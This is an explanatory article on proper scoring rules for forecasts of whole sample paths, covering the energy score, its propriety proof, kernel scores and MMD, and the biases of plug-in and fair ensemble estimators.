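# The Energy Score and Other Proper Scoring Rules for Forecasts of Whole Sample Paths

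## What is a forecast of a whole path, and how can it be scored?

A path forecast gives probabilities for an entire sequence of future values, such as the demand for a product on each of the next 28 days or the output of a wind farm in each hour of tomorrow. More familiar probabilistic forecasts give a separate range for each day or hour, while a path forecast also describes how the values depend on each other. After the period ends, a scoring rule compares the forecast with the one sequence that was observed and gives the result as a number. People use these scores to rank forecasting systems and, increasingly, to train them. The energy score is commonly used for whole paths. It is calculated from distances between sequences and extends a simpler score for single values.

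### What separate forecasts for each step leave out

A path is one complete sequence of values for one or more variables over the forecast horizon, the period the forecast covers. Forecasting systems usually represent a distribution over paths by drawing M sample paths from it. Each sampled path is called a member, and together the members form the ensemble. A user can estimate the probability of an event by the fraction of members in which it happens.

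A marginal distribution is the forecast for one variable at one time, taken alone. Dependence is how values at different times, or in different variables, vary together. A path forecast contains both, but the marginals do not determine the dependence.

Suppose a shop forecasts its demand for Monday and Tuesday. Each day's demand has mean 10 and variance 1, and r is the correlation between the two days. The variance of the two-day total is

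Var(Monday + Tuesday) = 1 + 1 + 2r = 2(1 + r).

If the days are uncorrelated, the total has variance 2. If a busy Monday usually means a busy Tuesday, with r = 0.9, the total has variance 3.8. The separate forecasts for Monday and Tuesday are the same in both cases. If demand is also jointly normal and the shop holds 23 units for the two days, the probability of running out is 1.7% in the first case and 6.2% in the second.

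Statisticians separate the marginals from the dependence between them with a copula, a joint distribution whose own marginals are all uniform between 0 and 1. Sklar's theorem (1959) states that every joint distribution consists of its marginals and a copula that joins them. *Interweaving Marginals into Multivariate Sample Paths* (Choi, Jang and colleagues, 2026) uses this to build paths from separate forecasts. With a Gaussian copula, the method first draws correlated normal numbers, one for each time step. It then converts each number into a probability level between 0 and 1 and looks up the value at that level in the marginal forecast for that step. Changing the correlations changes which values occur together but leaves every marginal unchanged. Only the numbers drawn at the start have to be normal, so the marginal forecasts can be skewed or have several peaks.

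*Foundation Model Forecasts* (Perez-Diaz, Loach and colleagues, 2025) proves that any continuous marginals over two or more steps are consistent with at least two joint distributions that assign different probabilities to events along the path. The proof uses two extreme copulas. In one, a high value on the first day always comes with an equally high value on the second; in the other, it always comes with an equally low one. For the shop with normal demand, the total has variance 4 under the first copula and is always exactly 20 under the second.

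This matters in practice because many forecasting models do not produce paths. *PathFM* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) notes that most leading time-series foundation models (large models pretrained on many series, which then forecast new ones) predict marginal quantiles, including Chronos-2, TimesFM-3 and Toto-2.0. The first Chronos model sampled paths, but its successors switched to quantiles. According to Perez-Diaz and colleagues, the developers reported better accuracy and much faster inference after the switch. The usual way to get paths with realistic correlations is to sample one step at a time and feed each sampled value back into the model. *Efficiently Generating Correlated Sample Paths from Multi-step Time Series Foundation Models* (Baron, Oreshkin and colleagues, 2025) notes that this can take a great deal of computation, and instead attaches a copula to the marginals to get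 correlated paths from a single pass through the model. The marginals do not determine which copula to use, so the modeller has to estimate it from past data or assume one, and the choice needs to be checked.

### Scores that make honesty the best policy

A scoring rule is a function S(F, y) that takes a forecast distribution F and the outcome y and returns a number. Here, lower scores are better. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) uses the opposite convention, in which higher is better, so its formulas appear below with the sign reversed.

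Write S(F, G) for the expected score of the forecast F when outcomes really follow the distribution G. The rule is proper if

S(G, G) ≤ S(F, G) for all F and G,

so that no forecast has a lower expected score than the true distribution. It is strictly proper if the two sides are equal only when F = G, so that every other forecast does worse. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, explain the condition through a forecaster who pays the score as a penalty. A rational forecaster who believes G will issue whichever forecast has the smallest expected penalty under G. If that forecast is something other than G, the rule pays people to misreport.

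Improper rules can look perfectly sensible. Take the squared error of the forecast mean plus the forecast variance:

(μ − y)² + σ².

This score, which statisticians have used to choose between models, penalizes vagueness as well as error, and so it can reward false certainty. Suppose tomorrow's demand has mean 10 and variance 1. A forecaster who reports exactly that has an expected score of 1 + 1 = 2. A forecaster who knows the same but claims to be certain of 10 has an expected score of 1 + 0 = 1. Lower scores are better, so the forecaster who claims false certainty does better on average, and collecting more days of data doesn't change this.

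Gneiting and Raftery show the same failure on real weather forecasts. They took 16,015 records of sea-level pressure over the North American Pacific Northwest from the first half of 2000, each with a 48-hour forecast from a five-member ensemble. The ensembles were too narrow. The typical error of the ensemble mean was 3.30 millibars and the typical spread was 2.13, a ratio of 1.55. They then turned each ensemble into a normal distribution centred on its mean, multiplied its standard deviation by a factor, and found the factor that gave the best average score under each scoring rule. Because the ensembles were too narrow, any reasonable factor is above 1.

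| Scoring rule | Proper? | Best factor |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous ranked probability score | yes | 1.62 |
| Spherical score | yes | 1.84 |
| Quadratic score | yes | 2.18 |
| Log score | yes | 2.41 |
| Linear score (forecast density at the outcome) | no | 0.05 |
| Probability score (forecast probability within 1 millibar of the outcome) | no | 0.02 |

The two improper rules favour nearly certain forecasts, and the system being scored was known to be overconfident. But both rules are based on the appealing idea that a forecast is good if it puts a lot of probability near what happened.

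The four proper rules also give different results. Propriety guarantees only that the true distribution gets the best expected score, and a normal distribution around the ensemble mean was presumably not the true one here. When all the forecasts are wrong to some degree, different proper rules can rank different ones best, and Waghmare and Ziegel point out that this remains so even with unlimited data. Choosing a proper score therefore still involves deciding which errors matter. The log score, for example, is the negative logarithm of the forecast density at the outcome, and it very harshly penalises outcomes that were nearly impossible under the forecast. Gneiting and Raftery trace its high factor to a number of cases in which the five members almost coincided.

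A good forecast is both calibrated and sharp. Calibration is the statistical agreement between forecast probabilities and what happens, so about 30% of the events given a probability of 30% should occur. Sharpness is how concentrated the forecast distribution is and, unlike calibration, doesn't depend on the outcomes. A forecast for the Fourth of July in Seattle that repeats the historical spread of temperatures on that date is calibrated by construction, but often not very sharp, because it ignores this year's weather. The falsely certain demand forecast in the earlier example is as sharp as a forecast can be, but badly calibrated. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, describe the aim as "maximizing the sharpness of the predictive distributions subject to calibration". A proper score reflects both properties in a single number.

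### The CRPS, a score for one value

The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, is the rule from the top of the table. It applies to a single number, such as one day's demand. Let F(x) be the forecast probability that the outcome is at most x. Then

CRPS(F, y) = ∫ (F(x) − 1{y ≤ x})² dx,

where 1{y ≤ x} is 1 if the outcome y turned out to be at most x, and 0 otherwise. At every threshold x the forecast has in effect given a probability for a yes-or-no event. The score squares the gap between that probability and the answer, and adds up the squares over all thresholds.

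For example, suppose a forecast gives probability 1/3 each to demands of 8, 10 and 12, and the observed demand is 11. For values between 8 and 10, the forecast probability that demand is at or below the value is 1/3 and the correct answer is 0, so the squared difference of 1/9 over a length of 2 contributes 2/9. Between 10 and 11 the probability is 2/3 and the answer is 0, which adds 4/9. Between 11 and 12 the probability is 2/3 and the answer is 1, which adds 1/9. The total is 7/9, or about 0.78. A forecast of exactly 10 would have scored 1, because the CRPS of a forecast without spread is the absolute error.

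There is a second form, which gives the same number without any thresholds:

CRPS(F, y) = E|X − y| − ½ E|X − X′|.

X and X′ are two independent draws from the forecast. The first term is the average distance from a draw to the outcome, which is (3 + 1 + 1)/3 = 5/3 in the example. The second term is half the average distance between two draws. Of the nine equally likely pairs, three have distance 0, four have distance 2 and two have distance 4, so the average is 16/9 and half of it is 8/9. The score is 15/9 − 8/9 = 7/9, as before.

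It takes one line to show that the CRPS is strictly proper. If outcomes follow G, the answer at threshold x is 1 with probability G(x), and the expected squared gap there is

(F(x) − G(x))² + G(x)(1 − G(x)).

The forecaster has no influence on the second part. The first is zero at every threshold only if F and G are the same distribution. (The argument needs distributions with a finite mean, which is rarely a worry in practice.)

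The second form also shows why the subtraction is needed. Suppose demand is normal with mean 10 and variance 1. If forecasts were scored only by average distance to the outcome, the honest forecast would have an expected score of 1.13 and the falsely certain forecast of 10 would have 0.80, so the rule would be improper in the same way as before. Subtracting half the average distance between draws lowers the honest forecast's expected score to 0.56. The certain forecast has no spread to subtract, so its expected score stays at 0.80.

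### Why adding up the CRPS over time is not enough

The obvious way to score a path is to compute the CRPS at each time step and add up the results. *Proper Scoring Rules for Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts based on Aggregation and Transformation* (Pic, Dombry and colleagues, 2024) describes this as common practice, across lead times and across locations. The sum is proper because the true path distribution has the true marginal at every step, so it minimises the expected value of each term and therefore of the sum. Any weighted sum of proper scores is also proper, as long as no weight is negative.

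But the sum is not strictly proper for paths, even though each term is strictly proper for its own day. Any path distribution with the right marginals has the same expected score as the true one. The shop's forecasts with r = 0 and r = 0.9 both have an expected sum of about 1.13 (0.56 for each day), whatever the true correlation is. The formula doesn't use the correlation, so the two forecasts get the same score for every possible pair of outcomes, and more data will not separate them.

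An example with two ensemble members shows this. One member has a demand of 9 on both days and the other has 11 on both days, so the totals are 18 and 22. If we swap the Tuesday values, the members become 9 then 11, and 11 then 9, and both totals are 20. Each day's values are still 9 and 11, so every CRPS is unchanged. Choi and colleagues use this kind of reshuffling as an experimental control. Every method they compare gets the same set of values for each variable at each time and can only change which values share a path.

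Step-by-step scores are enough for decisions that concern one time at a time. A furnace alarm, for example, needs only a good forecast of the temperature in each minute. The scores become a problem when they are used to judge the whole path. Yao and colleagues observe that the summaries reported by GIFT-Eval, fev-bench and TIME, three benchmarks for time-series models, cannot distinguish joint forecasts with the same marginals, even on tasks with several variables. Even Perez-Diaz and colleagues, who argue at length for path forecasts, list totals over a window among the tasks for which step-by-step scores suffice. These scores do suffice for the expected total, which is 20 for the shop under any correlation, but not for the distribution of the total, which the shop needs to decide how much stock to hold.

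Scoring dependence therefore requires a rule that applies to the whole path. The log score is one candidate, since it is also strictly proper for joint densities, but an ensemble is a set of sampled paths and has no density. The second form of the CRPS requires only draws from the forecast and a way to measure distance. Replacing absolute differences such as |X − y| with distances between whole paths turns it into the energy score.

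## How does the energy score work?

The energy score treats a path as a single list of numbers. For the daily demand for three products over two weeks, the list has 42. The Euclidean distance between two such lists, written ‖x − y‖, is the square root of the sum of the squared differences. If the forecast distribution is P and the path y occurs, the energy score is

ES(P, y) = E‖X − y‖^β − ½ E‖X − X′‖^β, with 0 < β < 2,

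where X and X′ are two independent draws from P. The usual choice is β = 1. Allen (2023), in *Weighted scoringRules*, a guide to an R package for forecast evaluation, writes the score without an exponent, and so does the documentation of a similar Python package, scoringrules' *Energy Score*. With β = 1 and a single number in the list, the formula is the CRPS.

The error term, E‖X − y‖^β, measures how far draws from the forecast lie from what happened. The spread term, ½ E‖X − X′‖^β, measures how far the draws lie from each other. As in the CRPS, subtracting the spread term removes the advantage an overconfident forecast would otherwise have. *Energy-Tweedie* (2025) describes this term as a reward for expressing uncertainty.

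The factor of one half sets the size of that reward. Suppose demand on each day is independent and normal with variance 1, and a forecaster has the right means but reports a standard deviation of s. With β = 1, the average distance from a draw to the outcome is proportional to √(1 + s²), and the average distance between two draws is proportional to s√2. If the score subtracted λ times the distance between draws, the forecaster would want to minimise

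√(1 + s²) − λ s√2.

With λ = 0, the expression is smallest at s = 0, where the forecast claims a certainty it doesn't have. With λ = 1, the expression keeps falling as s grows, so a vaguer forecast always scores better. With λ = ½, the minimum is at s = 1, the true value, for a path of any number of days.

### Two forecasts that the CRPS cannot separate

Forecast A gives equal weight to the paths (0, 0) and (2, 2), and forecast B gives equal weight to (0, 2) and (2, 0). Both therefore give 0 and 2 equal probability on each day. The outcome is (2, 2). The table uses β = 1 and also includes a forecast of the single path (1, 1), which is the mean of both A and B.

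| Forecast | CRPS on each day | Error term | Spread term | Energy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: (0, 0) or (2, 2) | 0.5 | 1.414 | 0.707 | 0.707 |
| B: (0, 2) or (2, 0) | 0.5 | 2 | 0.707 | 1.293 |
| Single path (1, 1) | 1 | 1.414 | 0 | 1.414 |

One of A's paths matches the outcome exactly and the other is √8, or 2.83, away from it, so their average distance from the outcome is 1.414. Both of B's paths are 2 away. In each forecast, the two paths are 2.83 apart. Two independent draws are the same path half the time, so the average distance between draws is 1.414, and the spread term is half of that, 0.707. This calculation treats the two paths as the whole forecast; a sample from a larger distribution would require choosing an estimator. The single path is also 1.414 from the outcome, but it has no spread to subtract.

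If (0, 2) had occurred instead, A and B would have swapped scores. If A is the true distribution, only (0, 0) and (2, 2) can occur, and in both cases A scores 0.707 and B scores 1.293, so B's expected score is higher by 0.586. A's expected score is still above zero because even a forecaster who knows the true distribution doesn't know which path will occur.

The square root in the distance is what ties the two days together. Gneiting and Raftery show that certain other distances also give proper scores, among them the plain sum of absolute differences with β = 1. That distance adds up day by day, so the resulting score is just the sum of the daily CRPS values, and A and B both get 1. (Waghmare and Ziegel include this case in a list of strictly proper scores, but the tie shows that it is only proper.)

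### From potential energy to wind forecasts

The score grew out of work on comparing data sets. Székely and Rizzo (2013), in *Energy statistics*, date the idea to lectures that Gábor Székely gave in the mid-1980s in Budapest, in the Soviet Union and at American universities. The name refers to Newton's gravitational potential energy, which depends on the distance between two bodies. Székely treated observations as the bodies and defined an energy that is zero only when a statistical hypothesis is true, for example that two samples come from the same distribution. He proved the central inequality for single numbers in his 1989 lecture notes.

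Székely's energy distance compares two distributions. The energy score is half the energy distance between the forecast and a distribution that puts all its probability on the observed outcome. Gneiting and Raftery introduced this scoring rule in a 2005 report that appeared in a journal in 2007. They derived its strict propriety from a theorem in a 2003 report by Székely and added a more general argument of their own.

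In an early application, *Assessing probabilistic forecasts of multivariate quantities* (2008) used the score on surface wind forecasts from a University of Washington ensemble, where each outcome is a wind vector. It points out two practical advantages, which hold for β = 1. The score has the same unit as the observations, and it puts single forecasts and ensembles on one scale, since the score of a single forecast is its distance from the outcome. The formula is the same whether the coordinates are the components of a wind at one moment or the values of a series on 28 days.

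### Why the true distribution has the lowest expected score

Suppose outcomes follow a distribution Q, and let Y and Y′ be independent draws from Q. The forecast P has the expected score

E‖X − Y‖^β − ½ E‖X − X′‖^β.

For the forecast Q, the same formula gives E‖Y − Y′‖^β − ½ E‖Y − Y′‖^β, which is ½ E‖Y − Y′‖^β. The difference between the two is the excess that a forecaster pays for issuing P instead of the truth:

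excess = E‖X − Y‖^β − ½ E‖X − X′‖^β − ½ E‖Y − Y′‖^β.

The energy distance between P and Q is 2E‖X − Y‖^β − E‖X − X′‖^β − E‖Y − Y′‖^β, so the excess is half the energy distance. Allen, Ginsbourger and Ziegel (2022) also note this in *Evaluating forecasts for high-impact events using transformed kernel scores*. If A is the truth and B the forecast, the excess is 2 − 0.707 − 0.707 = 0.586, which is the gap in the example.

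It isn't obvious that this quantity can never be negative, or that it is zero only when P = Q. Székely and Rizzo prove both with characteristic functions. The characteristic function of P is

φ_P(t) = E[exp(i t·X)] = E[cos(t·X)] + i E[sin(t·X)],

where t is a vector with as many coordinates as the path, and t·X multiplies the matching coordinates and adds up the products. Each t describes a wave running across the space of paths in a certain direction and with a certain frequency, and φ_P(t) is the average of that wave over draws from the forecast. Two distributions with the same characteristic function are the same distribution.

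The next step is to square the difference between the characteristic functions of P and Q. Because the draws are independent, multiplying out the square gives

|φ_P(t) − φ_Q(t)|² = 2E[1 − cos t·(X − Y)] − E[1 − cos t·(X − X′)] − E[1 − cos t·(Y − Y′)].

This is the energy distance with 1 − cos t·x in place of ‖x‖^β. To turn one into the other, we can take a weighted integral over all t. If the path has d coordinates, then

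∫ (1 − cos t·x) / ‖t‖^(d+β) dt = C ‖x‖^β,

where C is a positive constant that depends only on d and β. The reason is short. Rotating x doesn't change the integral, because the weight treats all directions alike, so only the length of x matters. Substituting s = ‖x‖t then takes a factor ‖x‖^β outside and leaves an integral that no longer depends on the length.

This integral also determines the range of β. Near t = 0 the weight is very large, but 1 − cos(t·x) shrinks like ‖t‖², so the integral stays finite as long as β < 2. Far from zero, the weight falls off quickly enough only if β > 0.

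Dividing the squared difference by ‖t‖^(d+β) and integrating both sides gives

excess = (1/2C) ∫ |φ_P(t) − φ_Q(t)|² / ‖t‖^(d+β) dt.

An integral of squares can't be negative, so the energy score is proper. Because characteristic functions are continuous, the integral is zero only if the two functions agree everywhere, which means P and Q are the same distribution. The score is therefore strictly proper.

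For forecasts A and B, the squared difference is 4 sin²(t₁) sin²(t₂). It is zero whenever t₁ or t₂ is zero, which is the case for every wave that varies with only one of the two days. Those waves contain all the information in the marginal distributions, which A and B share. The whole excess of 0.586 comes from waves that vary with both days.

The proof requires the average distances to be finite, so E‖X‖^β must be finite under both the forecast and the truth. With β = 1 this means a finite mean, which an ensemble always has. A smaller β can accommodate some heavy-tailed distributions that have no finite mean. The proof shows only that the excess is positive, and for errors in dependence it is often small.

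### What goes wrong when β reaches 2

With β = 2 the distances become squared distances, and most of the formula cancels. Write μ for the mean path of the forecast and V for the sum of the variances of all its coordinates. The average squared distance from a draw to the outcome is ‖μ − y‖² + V. The average squared distance between two draws is 2V, and half of that is V. So

ES(P, y) = ‖μ − y‖² + V − V = ‖μ − y‖².

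The score depends only on the mean. It is still proper, because the true distribution has the right mean, but so do many others. A forecaster can report any spread and any dependence without penalty. A, B and the single path (1, 1) all have the mean (1, 1), and their scores for the outcome (2, 2) converge as β rises:

| β | A | B | Single path (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.420 | 0.994 | 1.189 |
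| 1 | 0.707 | 1.293 | 1.414 |
| 1.5 | 1.189 | 1.639 | 1.682 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

When β is above 2, the score isn't proper. For example, with β = 4 and a quantity that is certain to be 0, the correct forecast of exactly 0 scores 0. A forecast that gives equal weight to −1 and 1 has an error term of 1 and a spread term of 4, so it scores −3, which is better than the correct forecast's score.

Any exponent β strictly between 0 and 2 gives a strictly proper score, but imperfect forecasts may rank differently under different exponents. A smaller β makes the score less sensitive to how far away a distant path is.

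### Rotation and rescaling

The energy score depends only on distances, so moving or rotating the forecast and the outcome together doesn't change it. Rotation can change the summed CRPS, however. Suppose we rotate the axes by 45 degrees by describing the two days by their total and their difference, both divided by √2. Forecast A then has paths (0, 0) and (2.83, 0), forecast B has (1.41, 1.41) and (1.41, −1.41), and the outcome is (2.83, 0). The energy scores are still 0.707 and 1.293, but the summed CRPS, which was 1 for both forecasts, is now 0.707 for A and 2.121 for B. The rotation has moved the dependence between the days into the marginals of the new coordinates, so it now affects the CRPS.

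An older distance by Harald Cramér integrates the squared difference between two cumulative distribution functions. In one dimension, it equals half the energy distance. In several dimensions, it changes when the axes rotate, which is awkward if the choice of axes is arbitrary. Székely and Rizzo give this as a motive for the energy distance, which does not change under rotation.

The invariance has a drawback for paths. Reordering the days in the same way for every path preserves all distances, so it leaves the energy score of a 28-day forecast unchanged. The formula therefore makes no use of the fact that day 5 comes right after day 4. The true path distribution still has the lowest expected score, but errors in how neighbouring days are related get no special weight.

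Multiplying all values by a positive number c multiplies the score by c^β, so converting every wind speed from knots to kilometres per hour doesn't change which forecast scores better. When a forecast covers several variables, changing the unit of only one can change the ranking, because it changes how much that variable contributes to the distances.

These properties nearly determine the score. Székely and Rizzo consider all distances of the form ∫ |φ_P(t) − φ_Q(t)|² w(t) dt, where w is a positive weight. If rotations must leave the distance unchanged, then w can depend only on the length of t. If the distance must be multiplied by c whenever the data are, then w(t/c) must equal c^(d+1) w(t). The only continuous weight that satisfies both conditions is a constant divided by ‖t‖^(d+1), which gives the energy distance with β = 1. For other values of β, multiplying the data by c multiplies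 the distance by c^β.

### Kernel scores and maximum mean discrepancy

The proof used very little about distance as such. We can replace ‖x − x′‖^β with another symmetric function ρ(x, x′) that is zero when x = x′, and define

S(P, y) = E[ρ(X, y)] − ½ E[ρ(X, X′)].

This is a kernel score, and it is proper if ρ is conditionally negative definite. That condition requires

Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢ aⱼ ρ(xᵢ, xⱼ) ≤ 0

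for any finite set of points and any weights that sum to zero. It looks technical, but it is propriety in another form. Let each weight be the probability that the forecast gives to a path minus its true probability. These weights sum to zero, and the excess is exactly −½ times the double sum, as *Generalized Engression Models* (2026) sets out. In the example, B's two paths have weight ½ and A's have weight −½. The double sum is −1.172, which again gives an excess of 0.586.

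Other members of the family include the CRPS, the Brier score for yes-or-no events and the variogram score, which compares differences between pairs of coordinates. *Generalized Engression Models* also lists the function

ρ(x, x′) = 1 − exp(−‖x − x′‖² / 2γ²),

which corresponds to the Gaussian kernel. It needs a bandwidth γ, which sets what counts as near. With γ = 1, a single path that misses by 10 scores almost exactly 1, and so does one that misses by 100. The energy score with β = 1 gives them 10 and 100. A bounded score may be preferable if a few extreme outcomes would otherwise dominate the average, but the user has to choose γ and change it whenever the units change. According to Waghmare and Ziegel, the energy scores are, up to a constant factor, the only kernel scores on paths that are unaffected by shifts and rotations and also scale with the units.

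Machine-learning researchers arrived at the same distances from another direction. A positive definite kernel k(x, x′) is a measure of similarity that implicitly turns each path into a list of features, possibly an infinite one. The maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, between P and Q is the distance between their average feature lists. The name comes from an equivalent definition, the largest difference in the mean of any function from a certain class. The squared MMD is

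MMD² = E[k(X, X′)] + E[k(Y, Y′)] − 2E[k(X, Y)].

Sejdinovic, Sriperumbudur and colleagues (2013), in *Equivalence of distance-based and RKHS-based statistics in hypothesis testing*, proved that the energy distance is of this kind. The link had been an open question, because the standard way of relating a kernel to a weight on characteristic functions needs a weight with a finite integral, and 1/‖t‖^(d+β) doesn't have one. The solution is a kernel that measures similarity relative to a fixed reference path v:

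k(x, x′) = ‖x − v‖^β + ‖x′ − v‖^β − ‖x − x′‖^β.

Substituting this into the formula for MMD² cancels every term containing v and leaves the energy distance. The excess expected score is therefore ½ MMD². Some definitions of the kernel include the factor of ½, and the excess is then MMD² itself.

*Learning Probabilistic Filters with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2026) describes the expectation of a kernel score as equivalent to the squared MMD. The two are equivalent for choosing between forecasts, but the expected score also contains ½ E‖Y − Y′‖^β, the spread of the outcomes themselves, which no forecaster can reduce. A forecast for a volatile series can therefore have a worse energy score than a forecast for a quiet one and still be closer to the true distribution.

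## How is the energy score computed from sampled paths?

The formula for the energy score contains two averages over the forecast distribution. A forecasting system usually supplies only M paths drawn from that distribution, so both averages must be estimated from those paths. The estimate of the first is the mean distance from the M paths to the observed path. The second is the mean distance between two independent draws. There are M² ways to pair the sampled paths, but M of them pair a path with itself, and the estimate depends on whether those are included.

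The plug-in estimator includes those M pairs, whose distance is always zero:

plug-in = (1/M) Σᵢ ‖xᵢ − y‖ − 1/(2M²) Σᵢ Σⱼ ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖.

The fair estimator divides by the number of pairs of different members instead:

fair = (1/M) Σᵢ ‖xᵢ − y‖ − 1/(2M(M − 1)) Σᵢ Σⱼ ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖.

The plug-in estimator gives the exact score of a forecast that consists of these M paths, each with probability 1/M. The fair estimator treats the paths as a sample and estimates the score of the distribution they came from. The two estimates can differ substantially when M is small. Forecast A from the earlier example, with the paths (0, 0) and (2, 2), scored 0.707 when (2, 2) occurred. If its two paths are independent draws from an underlying distribution, its fair score is 1.414 − 1.414 = 0. Under the same assumption, forecast B's score falls from 1.293 to 0.586.

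Papers do not always state which version of the energy score they report, and the version may depend on the software's default. Earth2Studio, NVIDIA's toolkit for weather models, computes the plug-in version unless the user asks for the fair one, which requires at least two ensemble members.

### Why the plug-in estimator favours narrow forecasts

Write D for E‖X − X′‖, the mean distance between two independent draws. In the double sum, M terms are zero and the other M(M − 1) have mean D. The plug-in estimator therefore subtracts, on average,

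M(M − 1)D / (2M²) = D/2 − D/(2M),

when it should subtract D/2. Its expected value is too high by D/(2M). The fair estimator has no such bias, because it divides the same sum by M(M − 1). Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *A Strictly Proper Scoring-Rule Theory for Calibrating Stochastic Car-Following Models*, give this derivation for simulators that produce whole trajectories of one car following another, and they recommend the fair form.

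The bias can affect rankings because D is larger for wider forecasts. The plug-in estimator therefore adds a penalty for spread, and a forecaster can lower the expected score by issuing members that are too close together.

The size of this effect is easy to work out in one dimension. Suppose outcomes follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and the M members are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation s. The difference between a member and the outcome has variance 1 + s², and the difference between two members has variance 2s². The mean absolute value of a normal variable with mean 0 is √(2/π) times its standard deviation. With c = 1 − 1/M, the expected plug-in score is

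√(2/π) × (√(1 + s²) − c s/√2).

Setting the derivative with respect to s to zero gives s/√(1 + s²) = c/√2, and therefore

s² = c² / (2 − c²).

Only c = 1, an infinite ensemble, gives the true value s = 1.

| Members | Best s under the plug-in score | Expected score at the best s | Expected score at s = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.746 | 0.846 |
| 5 | 0.69 | 0.658 | 0.677 |
| 10 | 0.83 | 0.615 | 0.621 |
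| 50 | 0.96 | 0.575 | 0.575 |
| Infinite | 1 | 0.564 | 0.564 |

With two members, a forecaster who puts both at 0, claiming complete certainty, has an expected score of 0.798, which beats the 0.846 of a forecaster who samples from the true distribution. With 50 members, the best s is still 4% too small, but narrowing the forecast improves the score by only about 0.0002, which noise would usually hide.

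The same values of s apply to normally distributed paths of any length and with any dependence, if the forecast has the right mean and its covariance matrix is s² times the true one. Both distances then change in the same proportions as in one dimension.

The bias also affects comparisons between ensembles of different sizes. For a perfect forecast the exact expected score is D/2, and the expected plug-in score is (1 + 1/M) times that. If two systems sample from the same correct distribution, and one issues 10 members and the other 50, the first will score almost 8% worse on average. A comparison of the underlying distributions should therefore use the fair estimator. But someone choosing a product for users who will see only those 10 members may want to keep the penalty, because a small ensemble describes the distribution more crudely.

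An unbiased score does not guarantee unbiased parameter estimates. Zhou and colleagues point out that when a modeller picks the parameter value with the lowest simulated score, the estimate generally has a bias of order 1/M, because minimising a noisy function is a nonlinear operation. Larger ensembles reduce this bias, but they are not a substitute for more forecast occasions.

### A stray member that costs nothing

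The fair estimator has a weakness of its own, which is easiest to see after a small rearrangement. Each member belongs to M − 1 pairs, so the mean distance to the outcome can also be taken pair by pair. The fair score is then the average, over all pairs of different members, of

½ (‖xᵢ − y‖ + ‖xⱼ − y‖ − ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖).

This is half the extra distance added by going from one member to the other through the outcome instead of directly. The extra distance can't be negative, so with β = 1 the fair score is never below zero.

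But the fair score reaches zero too easily. Suppose M − 1 members equal the outcome exactly and the last one lies at a distance d. Every pair contains at least one member equal to the outcome, so no pair has a detour and the score is a perfect 0 for any d. This happened with forecast A, where one path matched the outcome. Its other path could have been (200, 200) instead of (0, 0) and the fair score would still have been 0.

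The correct forecast still has the lowest expected score when members are independent draws, since a distribution that produces one stray member will sometimes produce two. But the difference in score can be small. Suppose the outcome is certain to be 0 and a forecast puts 1% of its probability on 100. The error term is 1 and the spread term is 0.99, so even the exact energy score is only 0.01. During training, moving the stray member in the degenerate case does not change the loss, so the gradient does not push it back toward the outcome.

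Lang, Alexe and colleagues (2026) introduced a remedy in *AIFS-CRPS*, which describes a weather model trained at the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). Their "almost fair" CRPS is a weighted average of the two estimators,

almost fair = α × fair + (1 − α) × plug-in,

with α slightly below 1. The plug-in score of the degenerate ensemble is d/M − (M − 1)d/M² = d/M², so the mixture charges (1 − α)d/M² for the stray member. This is a small amount, but it grows with the distance. The price is a fraction 1 − α of the plug-in bias. With α = 0.95 and two members, the best s in the normal example is 0.95, compared with 0.38 for the plug-in score. The original is a score for single values, but the algebra also holds for distances between paths.

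It is less clear how often the degeneracy causes trouble in practice. *Learning Probabilistic Filters with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* reports that the plug-in and fair versions of the energy score generally led to similar test performance at the ensemble sizes tested. It uses the plug-in version throughout, partly because of the risk of degeneracy in smaller ensembles.

### When members are not independent

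The fair estimator is unbiased only if the members are independent draws from one distribution. Many ensembles break this condition, sometimes on purpose.

Take an extreme case with two members that a forecaster places at −a and a every time, while outcomes are normal with mean 0 and variance 1. Under the plug-in score the best choice is a = 0.67, which puts the members at the quartiles of the true distribution. That is a sensible way to summarise a distribution with two points. Under the fair score, any outcome that falls between the two members scores 0, so it always pays to move them further apart:

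| Position of the members | Expected plug-in score | Expected fair score |
|---|---|---|
| ±0.67 | 0.636 | 0.298 |
| ±2 | 1.017 | 0.017 |
| ±3 | 1.501 | 0.001 |

A forecaster who issues the true distribution has an expected score of 0.564, and no forecast distribution can have a lower one, so 0.298 and 0.001 cannot be estimates of any distribution's expected score. They result from applying a formula for random draws to members that someone has placed deliberately. *Learning Probabilistic Filters* gives the general case for the plug-in score, where placing M points freely to minimise their expected score means finding the M equally weighted points with the smallest energy distance to the true distribution.

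Members can also become dependent in a less obvious way, when a correction makes each one depend on the others. Roberts (2026), in *Ensemble-Size-Dependence of Deep-Learning Post-Processing Methods*, works through an example with the CRPS. Each member, like the observation, is the sum of a predictable signal and its own independent noise. All the variances are 1, so the raw forecast is reliable, meaning that members and observations behave like draws from the same distribution. A correction then multiplies the ensemble mean by b and each member's deviation from that mean by c. Every corrected member depends on the ensemble mean, so the members are no longer independent.

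The raw forecast already has the right distribution given the signal, so b and c should both be 1. With three members, however, minimising the expected fair CRPS gives b = 0.75 and c = 2.37, which makes the ensemble spread 2.45 times as large as would be consistent with the error of the ensemble mean. The expected fair score falls from 0.564 to 0.446, so the correction appears to improve the forecast by 21% when it actually makes it worse. The spread is still 24% too large with 10 members and 2% too large with 100.

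The plug-in estimator isn't safe either, but its errors are milder in this example. With three members it gives b = 0.75 and c = 0.97. The spread then matches the error, but the members' total variance across occasions is only 69% of the observations' variance. Dependence changes the mean distance between two members. The fair estimator rewards half of that change, while the plug-in estimator rewards only (M − 1)/(2M) of it, or a third for three members.

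Roberts finds the same pattern in real forecasts, using two neural networks trained with the fair CRPS to correct ECMWF forecasts of weekly mean temperature up to six weeks ahead. The "ensemble transformer" shares information between ensemble members, while the "trajectory transformer" processes each member separately and shares information only between the weeks of that member's path.

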